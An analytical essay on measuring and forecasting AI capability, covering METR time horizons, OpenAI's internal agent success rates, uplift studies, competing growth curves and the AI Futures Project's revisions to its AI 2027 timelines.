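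Dropping uncertain sessions can greatly distort the measured success rate. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 30 clearly succeed, 35 clearly fail and 35 are unclear. Without the unclear tasks, the reported success rate is 30 out of 65, or 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 65%. The classifier may also count a task as a success when the work only looks finished. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that assignments that appear complete can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

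It also matters whether a success with human help counts. The September report did count such successes, and in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, a person had stepped in at least once. In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out, "under human direction", well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Because the definition includes human direction, the announcement could be true even if agents fail most tasks of four to eight hours when they work alone.

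### When people delegate different tasks

OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports. The overall success rate is an average over the kinds of task:

$$\text{overall success} = \sum_k w_k\,p_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the share of delegated tasks of kind $k$, and $p_k$ is the agents' success rate on them. The average rises if agents get better at each kind of task, but also if researchers delegate more of the easy kinds.

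There is some evidence that researchers shifted toward tasks at which agents succeed more often. According to OpenAI's September report, researchers used agents mostly to write code for research and infrastructure in January. By August, they used them much more for technical help and monitoring, which had the highest success rates in the November data. But they also began to delegate longer and more high-level tasks, which probably lowered the average success rate.

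The mix of tasks would have to change a lot to explain the whole improvement. As a rough calculation, if researchers delegated only two kinds of task, monitoring at a constant 79% and inference code at a constant 25%, monitoring would have to grow from none of the delegated tasks to almost 40% of them to raise the average from about 25% to 46%. A shift that large within one range of task lengths seems unlikely, so the agents themselves probably got better too.

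OpenAI could separate the two effects by running the model it used in March on a sample of October's tasks. It could also publish an average that keeps March's mix of tasks fixed.

### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses these data to argue that the famous charts of AI progress are badly misleading about real work. He puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google, which published a similar chart for a single period with its model Gemini Argon.

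Naam measures benchmark performance with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Among the models that METR has tested, a rise of about five ECI points goes with a doubling of the 80% horizon, so Naam estimates a model's horizon from its ECI score. The estimates are roughly 9 hours for OpenAI and 6 hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as the real horizons. The original *AI 2027* scenario, a 2025 forecast of very rapid AI progress, predicts task lengths more than 100 times the real ones.

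Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend. If the gap is widening, forecasters can't correct for it by dividing every horizon by 33.

Part of the gap arises because the two sides count human time differently. The people who set METR's task times were generally skilled but often new to the particular problem. Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field could often finish much faster, up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who knows the company's code, this difference could explain up to a factor of ten. A full factor of ten would leave gaps of about 3 times for OpenAI and 4 times for Google. If experts are only three times as fast, gaps of 11 and 14 times would remain.

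Climate researchers made a similar correction when they stopped comparing modeled air temperatures with measured water temperatures. But the difference in human time still matters to employers, because a company that reads "nine hours" as nine hours of its own experts' time will expect far too much of an agent.

The benchmark side of Naam's comparison is also an extrapolation. The longest measured 80% horizon he mentions is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. That is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, compared with the extrapolated 33 times, although OpenAI's newer models would presumably do better than Mythos on the benchmark. An error of five ECI points would change the factor of 33 to 16 or 66.

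### Tasks that nobody could complete

Benchmark designers remove broken or impossible tasks, but researchers who delegate real work sometimes ask for things that are ambiguous, depend on a faulty tool or can't be done at all. Agents fail these tasks however capable they are. If a share $u$ of the tasks is impossible, the success rate at every task length is multiplied by $(1-u)$.

The effect on the 80% horizon is surprisingly large. The next table uses the invented model from the previous section, which has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 30 minutes:

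| Share of impossible tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 10% | 96 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 20% | 72 minutes | None |

If one task in five is impossible, even a perfect model can't succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a minute, so it would have no 80% horizon.

Naam raised OpenAI's success rates to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for errors in the agents' tools, so his estimate of 16 minutes is longer than the unadjusted data would give. He says the uncertainty in this adjustment doesn't change his conclusions much. But the adjustment affects the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon, and nobody knows exactly how many of the tasks were impossible.

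### Is the gap widening?

METR's logistic curve can turn OpenAI's published success rates into rough horizons. This takes two points for each month. The middle of each range on a logarithmic scale is 2.8 hours for the shorter tasks and 5.7 hours for the longer ones. The curves through these points give:

| | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 2.6 times |
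| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The October value for 80% equals Naam's, but partly by luck, since he adjusted the success rates and this calculation does not.

A benchmark horizon that doubles every four months grows 3.4 times in seven months. On real tasks at OpenAI, the horizon at 50% success grew at close to that pace, but the horizon at 80% success hardly grew. The same data can therefore support the claim that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening quickly or only a little, depending on the success rate used.

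The 80% figures are also much less certain. The published data begin at two hours, and both figures lie far below that, so a small change in the curve's slope moves them a lot. If agents had completed 32% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes instead of 16, and it would have more than doubled since March. The 50% horizon would change by only about eight minutes. Naam's estimate should be steadier than this one because he had monthly results for several task lengths.

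Errors in the estimated task lengths make success seem to depend less on length than it does, so the curve is too flat and the estimated 80% horizon is too short. If a one-hour task is mistakenly put in the four-to-eight-hour group, agents are more likely to complete it than the group's other tasks, which raises the group's success rate. A long task mislabeled as short lowers the short group's success rate. The problem is smaller for tasks that METR has timed people doing.

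Even on METR's own tasks, the 50% horizon has risen faster than the 80% horizon. According to a forum post by tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, the 50% horizon rose by half between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, from 92 to 137 minutes, while the 80% horizon rose by a quarter, from 20 to 25 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 later raised the 80% horizon only to 27 minutes.

One reader replied to tdo that 25 minutes seemed strong evidence against the curve in *AI 2027*, which reached four hours at the end of 2025 on that reader's graph. The reader could not see how a model would reach that level that year. The curve did turn out to be too fast, but according to Naam, Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours only months later. METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime, which may account for part of the jump, but a few slow months at 80% are still weak evidence of a lasting slowdown.

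### Which success rate matters

An agent that fails more than half of its tasks can still save time. Let $T$ be the time a person needs for the task, $c$ the time needed to write the request and check the result, and $p$ the agent's chance of success. If the person does the task from scratch whenever the agent fails, the expected time is

$$c + (1-p)\,T$$

This is less than $T$ when $p > c/T$. For a three-hour task with 20 minutes of instructions and checking, delegation saves time on average if the agent succeeds more than 11% of the time. At a 46% success rate, the person spends an average of 117 minutes instead of 180.

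High reliability matters more when checking is slow or when a hidden mistake does damage. If checking takes two hours, the agent has to succeed two times out of three before delegation saves any time. Naam relies only on the 80% horizon, which is therefore not enough to judge whether agents are useful to researchers. It is a better guide to whether a company could leave them unsupervised, which many forecasts of runaway progress depend on.

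### Messier tests

Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* anticipated part of Naam's objection. It argues that horizons can differ by many orders of magnitude between tasks, so short horizons on some real work are unsurprising. Its example is OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks that take people about two minutes each. People completed 73% of them, while the best AI systems of the time completed just over 40%, even though AI could already search long texts far faster than any person. Those scores are old, but the argument still holds. Naam's 16 minutes is specific to one company's mix of tasks, just as a METR horizon is specific to METR's tasks.

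80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists the nature of the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting artificial general intelligence. It describes attempts to measure this gap, including simulated vending machines and a real café where an AI manager has to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

SWE-bench tests AI models on real programming problems and counts a solution as correct if it passes automatic tests. According to emptysqua.re's *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, METR studied these solutions and found that about half of those that passed would not be good enough for a project to accept. A model that scores 80% on the benchmark might then produce acceptable work about 40% of the time. Human programmers' first attempts also get rejected, so the fair comparison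 is with their rejection rate.

False successes also occur in real research projects. METR tried AI models on the public contest to train a small language model faster. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but The Decoder reports that when METR checked their gains carefully, they were random noise. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the AI models' ideas could in principle go into the project, though many were not very original.

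On 20 November 2026 METR published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new task set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

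Tasks that need judgement gave a very different result. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the creative tasks and was not surprised that the models fell short.

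If benchmark trends overstate what AI does in real work, a likely reason is the way companies train their models. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. It is harder to apply to a task like choosing a research direction, where success may take months to show. Benchmarks favour the same checkable tasks, so they measure AI where training has improved it most.

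These tests provide little evidence yet about the trend in judgement. If every model scores zero on a task, nobody can tell whether the newest model came closer to succeeding than the last. METR would need people to grade the quality of each design, including designs by older models.

Researchers at OpenAI likewise told the company that agents lack "research taste", and they credited humans with almost all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. But Infobae reports that some people working on the first stage of training for the later model developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and that one credited it with key insights.

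### What people report and what researchers measure

If benchmark tasks are too clean to represent real work, asking people who use AI may not give a more reliable answer. The developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had sped up their work when it had slowed them down.

On average, work that would have taken them 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, but they believed it had taken about 80. They therefore overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing the twelvefold productivity that Anthropic's staff reported by 1.5 would still leave a factor of eight, but nobody knows whether the same correction applies to different people using much better agents. METR distrusted the Anthropic figure for other reasons too. Infobae reports that staff answered the polls with little effort.

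METR repeated its trial with newer models. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that these models probably do speed developers up by a material amount, but that this kind of experiment no longer gives reliable results. Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they did not want to work without AI when they expected it to make them faster.

A study measures too small a benefit from AI when developers keep out the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI. With AI, five of them take 20 minutes and the other five still take an hour, so the average time falls by a third. If she keeps three of the fast tasks out of the study, the average for the remaining seven falls by only 19%.

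Many developers also run several agents at once, which makes time per task a misleading measure. A developer who needs 30 minutes for a task may set three agents to work on three tasks and finish them all in 45 minutes. She completes twice as much work per hour, but each task takes 50% longer from start to finish, so the experiment that once corrected people's false impressions would record a slowdown.

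OpenAI asked 101 people in its research organisation what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of the team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. If a team with agents and 60% of its people can do as much as the full team without agents, each remaining person is about 1.7 times as productive. This assumes that output is proportional to headcount, and the answers are still opinions. But having to decide what to give up probably makes people think harder than a casual poll does, and 1.7 is far lower than 12.

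Some evidence about real work doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. OpenAI's September report describes a drop in posts in one of its main internal technical support channels, which OpenAI could not attribute to people moving to another human-run channel. One team stopped holding its help sessions. This is good evidence that agents have replaced some help from colleagues, but not that research as a whole is faster.

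### From more code to more results

AI appears to have a smaller effect on finished products than on individuals' activity. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised developers' coding activity by up to 180%, but raised releases of new software versions by only 30%.

Both numbers can be correct because writing code is only part of the work behind a release, which also includes deciding what to build, testing and fixing problems. If coding is 36% of that work, speeding it up 2.8 times without speeding up the rest produces releases 1.3 times as often. Some of the extra activity may also have little value. Releases may have become larger too, in which case counting them understates the benefit.

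The same pattern appears at OpenAI. Between May and October, agents' daily running time per researcher rose more than elevenfold, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days. Researchers also ran more experiments than ever in August, although the company had much more computing power by then. But according to the same Russian article, OpenAI's best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the ECI. That is only 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the period since late 2024, and the two figures cover different periods and may not be on exactly the same scale.

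This doesn't mean the agents contributed almost nothing. Most of the growth in their use is very recent, and agents that researchers ran in October couldn't have helped build a model that came out in September. If the agents do speed up research, the effect should appear in the scores of models that finish training in 2027.

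## What do projections of AI capability rest on, and where do they agree?

Forecasters can project AI capability by extending the curve of past results, modelling what drives progress, or asking informed people for their judgement. Few of them doubt that AI systems will become more capable, but their dates for the most advanced milestones differ by decades.

### Three kinds of curve

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took the 15 leading models in METR's data, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the same points:

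$$h(d) = \frac{\gamma}{1 + e^{-(\delta_1 d + \delta_2)}}$$

Here $h$ is the horizon of a model released on date $d$, and $\gamma$ is a ceiling. At first the curve looks like an exponential. Growth is fastest at the inflection point, where the horizon is half the ceiling, and then it slows. METR had put this point far in the future, but in the new fit it was 6 June 2025, which had already passed.

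The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues concede that the comparison is not fair, because they chose their curve to minimise exactly this error, while METR minimised the error in the logarithm of the horizon. If a curve gives 150 minutes for a model that managed 120, and 3 minutes for a model that managed 3 seconds, the first estimate is off by 25% and the second by a factor of 60, yet the squared error in minutes is about 100 times larger for the first. A curve fitted to minimise squared error in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the newest models, which have the longest horizons.

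The inflection date also implies a ceiling. The horizons that tdo lists are 92 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 110 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. The curve must have been at roughly 100 minutes at its inflection in June, so it would level off at roughly twice that, or 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released within days of the newest model in the data, had a horizon of 289 minutes, so the ceiling was already too low before the paper appeared in February 2026.

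Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate model, which multiplies two abilities:

$$h(d) = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\big(1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\big)$$

Here $b$ is the base model's ability and $r$ is the contribution of reasoning, and each follows its own S-curve. The inflection point was in November 2024 for the base model, just after the first reasoning model, and in June 2026 for reasoning. The resulting curve stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off.

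A product of several S-curves, spaced out in time, can look exponential for a long time. If three technologies each grow in proportion to $e^x$ at first, their product grows as $e^{3x}$. When the first levels off, growth falls to about $e^{2x}$, then to $e^x$, and finally it stops. Exponential growth lasts only as long as new technologies replace those that have leveled off, so anyone who extends the exponential is also predicting more breakthroughs.

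A third possibility is growth faster than exponential, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. No real quantity can do that, so the curve must eventually stop fitting the data, but it may describe them well until then.

The next table compares the horizons these curves project for September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The exponential and the faster curve start from GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes in August 2025.

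| Curve | 50% horizon in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | about 3 hours |
| Exponential, doubling every seven months | 8 hours |
| Two S-curves multiplied | less than 25 hours |
| Exponential, doubling every four months | 21 hours |
| Each doubling 10% faster, starting at four months | 30 hours |

The limit of 25 hours for the two S-curves is generous. In June 2026 their product was about 6 hours, and each curve was at least halfway to its ceiling, so the product could not quadruple after that.

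METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, provides a test of these projections. Faisal reports a horizon of one working week, or 40 hours, for models such as GPT-6 Astra. That rules out the single S-curve, which is too low by a factor of more than ten, and counts against the two multiplied S-curves and METR's own seven-month trend. The new task set differs from the old one, so the comparison is rough and can't show which of the last two rows of the table is more accurate. If GPT-5's horizon was three hours, as METR later estimated, those rows become 28 and 39 hours.

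So the curve with the smallest error on past data made the worst forecast. Ge and colleagues had offered it only as a plausible alternative to be tested against later data. A later version of the paper, for the machine-learning conference ICML, has a much firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The 2026 scores are evidence against that claim, though they don't rule out an S-curve with a much higher ceiling.

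Extrapolating from a mix of trends worked better, but still not well. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. Less than two months later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this already felt much too conservative. The reported horizon of a working week is about equal to her upper figure.

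The choice of curve also depends on the unit of measurement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 to 30 minutes therefore took far less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no measure of AI capability has equal steps.

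A forecast of when AI can do a particular job avoids this problem only if the forecaster knows which score corresponds to that job. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* estimated that AI companies could do research about twice as fast once models had time horizons of about six months. In October 2026, when the reported horizons of public models were closer to a week, METR's investigators thought Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. Either the horizon is a poor guide to the speed of research, or at least one of these estimates is far off.

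### Models in which AI speeds up its own development

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, models the cause of AI progress as well as its past pace. In its model, better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI. The model measures progress in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. An algorithm that needs half the computing power for the same result doubles effective compute.

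The main milestone in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) is the automated coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This definition compares the value of the two, so AI could meet it without being able to do everything the engineers do. Similarly, a farmer may prefer losing his farmhands to losing his tractor, even though the tractor can't mend a fence.

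The model requires an estimate of how much effective compute an automated coder would take. The group originally inferred this from METR's time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, list two serious weaknesses of that method. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. People also disagree about whether the horizon grows faster than exponentially as effective compute increases, and the answer can change the predicted date enormously.

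They added company revenue and coding uplift as alternatives, and prefer uplift. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and the group extrapolates the gain, which is uplift minus 1. In an invented example, AI makes programmers 3 times as fast, so the gain is 2, and the gain doubles every six months. If an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 33, the gain has to reach 32, which takes four doublings, or two years. If the required uplift is 129, it takes three years. The real requirement is uncertain for uplift too.

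The feedback has an even larger effect. Let $s(x)$ be the factor by which AI speeds up progress after the equivalent of $x$ more years at the old pace. The time to a milestone that is $X$ such years away is

$$t = \int_0^X \frac{dx}{s(x)}$$

Take a milestone three years away at the old pace, and let AI currently speed up progress 1.7 times:

| What happens to the speed-up | Time to the milestone |
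|---|---|
| It disappears after one more year's worth of progress | 31 months |
| It stays at 1.7 | 21 months |
| It rises by 1 with each year's worth of progress | 12 months |

Every row starts from the same measurement of the present. The first describes a company that runs into a bottleneck, such as too few chips for its experiments, and the third describes strong feedback. The present rate of progress alone can't show which of them is right.

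In spring 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030 (AI Productivity, *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer*, 2026). They use the same model but choose different parameters. Kokotajlo thinks, for example, that an AI system could improve so quickly that its horizon always stays ahead of the tasks it needs to do. The AI Futures Project also acknowledges a "pure vibes-level difference" between the two forecasters about how far coding agents will get if they keep improving as they have.

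The medians shortened only slightly in August, then a great deal in November. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) focuses on a more demanding milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. A company would rather rely on such AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. All the authors now expect it to arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Such an AI could presumably replace programmers too, so the automated coder would also have to arrive by then.

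The largest single reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From it, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it was historically. Even the most aggressive version of their model, less than three months old, had given this much acceleration a chance of less than 4%. They then estimated the arrival of a superhuman researcher in several ways:

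| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that employees report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the model's simulated futures that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

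The last method resembles weighting climate models by how well they match observations. But a filter that discards more than 96% of the simulated futures leaves only an extreme part of the model's range, where its assumptions are least tested. When the authors also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted arrival moved later. They tried to work out why their model had been so wrong but reached no strong conclusion.

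The five estimates are also less independent than they look, because much of the input comes from one company. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the underlying figures. Anthropic's index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 since. Under other assumptions about task difficulty, the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one could be anywhere from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. A forecaster who started from OpenAI's 16.4 points a year would see far less reason to bring the date forward.

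### What people expect when asked

Surveys and forecasting platforms leave it to the respondents to weigh trends, causes and everything else. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, review them for RAND, an American research organisation. (They state that language models wrote most of the first draft and that people checked and revised it.)

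The largest survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss is by Katja Grace and colleagues, who asked thousands of AI researchers in 2023 and published the full results in 2025. The median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey from the previous year. The median for the full automation of labour was 2116. This gap is strangely long, since a machine that is better at every task should be able to do every job. Sarma and colleagues read the second milestone as requiring deployment in the economy as well as capability, which would explain part of the gap. But they also report that wording the same milestone differently can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. The medians are therefore better evidence of a change in opinion than of a particular year. The survey also predates the first reasoning models.

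Prediction markets and models based on computing power put general AI in the 2030s. Estimates for "weak" and "strong" general AI, as defined by the forecasting platform Metaculus, fell from about 50 years away to about five, counted from 2025.

Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, considers the same evidence as Lifland and colleagues and puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%. Assuming no attempt to slow down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

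These dates refer to different things:

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues' survey (2023) | Machines outperform people at every task | Median 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues' survey (2023) | Full automation of labour | Median 2116 |
| Kokotajlo (spring 2026) | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
| Lifland (spring 2026) | Automated coder | Median mid-2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues (November 2026) | Superhuman AI researcher, without a deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
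| Lifland and colleagues (November 2026) | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz (November 2026) | Superhuman AI researcher | Below 50% in 2027 |

Some forecasts with different dates can all be right because they define capability differently. A company could have an automated coder in 2028 while people still outperformed machines at many other tasks until 2047. But definitions don't explain all the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions from the same data.

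### How far the agreement goes

Forecasters largely agree that AI will continue to improve at tasks with checkable answers. Even Naam, who thinks the famous charts mislead people about real work, calls current capabilities impressive. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the best available AI can hardly get worse. If a new model is worse, its developer can keep using the old one. By contrast, the Atlantic circulation could strengthen or weaken, so agreement on its direction rules out a real possibility. Forecasters disagree about how fast AI capability will rise, how strongly AI speeds up its own development, and when it will reach a given milestone.

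Sarma and colleagues find that surveys, markets and models have all moved towards earlier dates, and they argue that this agreement across independent methods strengthens the signal. But the methods are not very independent. Witkin quotes the AI Futures Project calling METR's time horizon the best benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI, and Fox describes METR's time horizon chart as a key reference for the *International AI Safety Report*, a broad review of AI's capabilities and risks. An error in the chart would therefore affect many of these forecasts.

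Many of the most alarmed forecasters also changed their dates within days of reading the same METR report, even though Anthropic had redacted most of its evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the people who focus on such extreme risks as "a small world" whose premises remain contested. Most of them still think a catastrophe is more likely to be a few years away than a few months away. Mowshowitz objects that many had reason to revise their forecasts earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their progress. If he is right, the sudden shift in November reflects when people noticed the evidence much more than how strong it is. One influential group thinks superhuman AI will arrive in 2027, under a stated condition, but it would be false to say that experts agree on this.

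### Why climate projections have firmer ground

AI forecasting has no law comparable to the physics behind the projected weakening of the Atlantic circulation, which will still hold in 2100. Researchers have found that a model's errors in predicting text fall in a regular pattern as they add computing power. Sarma and colleagues count this pattern among the real predictive signals, but no established law connects it to whether an AI system can choose a good experiment or run a project for a month. Forecasters have to estimate that connection from the disputed record of observed trends.

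Companies are spending more on chips and research, and they keep what works. This is a reason to expect AI to keep improving that doesn't depend on the disputed record, but there is no similar argument for the AI Futures Project's dates. The idea that AI can speed up research is independent of METR's report, but the estimate of the current speedup comes from it. An error in that estimate directly affects the forecast dates, and the feedback in the model can enlarge the error.

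The record is also short. Ge and colleagues had only 15 leading models, spanning less than seven years, while temperature records go back to 1850. Climate scientists can also run a model 50 times to see how much of a trend is chance, but nobody can rerun the years since 2019 to find out whether reasoning models would have appeared two years later, or not at all.

Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions test influential AI models as critically as researchers test climate models. The tests would include changing the main assumptions one at a time and comparing earlier predictions with what happened.

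### What a pause would do to a projection

An estimate of how soon AI could reach a milestone if companies develop it as fast as technically feasible is a projection, because it assumes that nobody deliberately slows down. With invented numbers, let the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 be 60% without a slowdown and 20% with one, and let the chance of a slowdown be 30%. The forecast, which covers both cases, is then

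$$0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.48$$

An event that is likely in the projection is now slightly less likely than not in the forecast, although no one has changed their mind about the technology.

The chance of a slowdown is not negligible. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI abandoned the planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns and that AI executives have jointly called for slower progress. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, and their warning could help bring one about. Their 2027 date would then no longer apply.

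If the leading companies stopped training new models for most of 2027 and no superhuman researcher appeared, this would not refute the projection, just as a large volcanic eruption would not refute a climate projection that assumed none. But forecasters could use a minor delay as an excuse for a failed prediction. Cancelling a public release need not slow research, since the company can still use the model internally. OpenAI had also released a successor, Astra 6.2, by late November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*. Forecasters therefore need to state in advance which measures count as a slowdown, how long these must last, and how much they would delay each milestone.

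## How can AI forecasts be reconciled with the disputed record?

Forecasters who write a detailed scenario can later compare it with events and adjust its remaining dates without starting again. The AI Futures Project has done this twice with *AI 2027*. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) explain that if events are roughly on track, forecasters can estimate how fast reality is moving compared with the scenario and adjust the rest of the forecast to match.

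### The pace of reality

Lifland and Kokotajlo express this speed as a fraction. At a pace of 100% reality keeps up with the scenario, and at 50% it takes twice as long to cover the same ground. In February 2026 they put the overall pace of their quantitative predictions at about 65%. If $t_0$ is the date of publication, $t$ the date of an event in the scenario and $s$ the pace, the event moves to

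$$t_{\text{new}} = t_0 + \frac{t - t_0}{s}$$

The scenario appeared in April 2025. In it, AI takes over coding around the start of 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Other paces give these dates:

| Pace | AI takes over coding | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | March 2028 | November 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |

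The pace is a scaling factor like the ones climate researchers use to correct a model's warming, except that it adjusts the timing of events rather than the size of a change. It has the same weakness, because the shape of the curve still comes from the scenario. At a 65% pace, the scenario's one year between coding automation and superintelligence becomes about a year and a half, but nothing in 2025 tested how long that step takes.

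Lifland and Kokotajlo don't expect the pace to stay constant either, because they think computing power and research staff will grow more slowly in later years. Allowing for this moved one of their two dates from late 2027 to mid-2028 and the other from mid-2029 to mid-2030.

### What the average leaves out

The figure of 65% combines very different quantities. On the programming test SWE-bench Verified, the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The company's valuation rose from $300 billion to $500 billion, but this took about six months instead of the predicted two. Computing power grew mostly as predicted.

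Averaging such paces can give a misleading date. Suppose one measure moves at 20% of the scenario's pace and another at 110%. The average is 65%, which moves an event from month 21 of the scenario to month 32. But if the event requires both kinds of progress, it happens at the slower pace, in month 105, and if either is enough, it happens at the faster pace, in month 19.

The result also depends on how forecasters group their predictions. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Taken individually, the 15 have a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%, while averaging by category gives 58–66%. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer averaging by category because they are less uncertain about how much computing power companies will have than about what AI will be able to do with it. Climate researchers face the same choice when an ensemble contains several near-copies of one model.

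The same measurement can be ahead of or behind a forecast, depending on which trajectory it is compared with. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 104% of the pace of one trajectory from the group's 2025 model, but at 66% of the pace of the trajectory in its published graph, which contained an error. The choice of trajectory matters even more for the end of 2026. At the scenario's speed, the 2025 model reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by then, while a trajectory in the newer model reaches about a year.

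Uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the work, scored only 17%. One of the forecasters said in a discussion at Second Thoughts that the score was so low mostly because the group had revised its estimate of the starting level. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the scenario had uplift rising from 1.30 to 1.60 in a year, and the forecasters later decide that it really rose from 1.05 to 1.35. Uplift grew by 0.30, as predicted, but it ended only 0.05 above the original starting point, which is 17% of the predicted rise. The pace fraction therefore doesn't distinguish between a level that is behind schedule and slow growth, which have different consequences for the future.

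In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues graded the scenario again and found that progress was at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Kokotajlo used 75%, which puts the automated coder in mid-2027. However, the group had also dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the disappointing one for SWE-bench, and split uplift into public and internal figures. The higher grade is therefore weak evidence that progress sped up between February and August.

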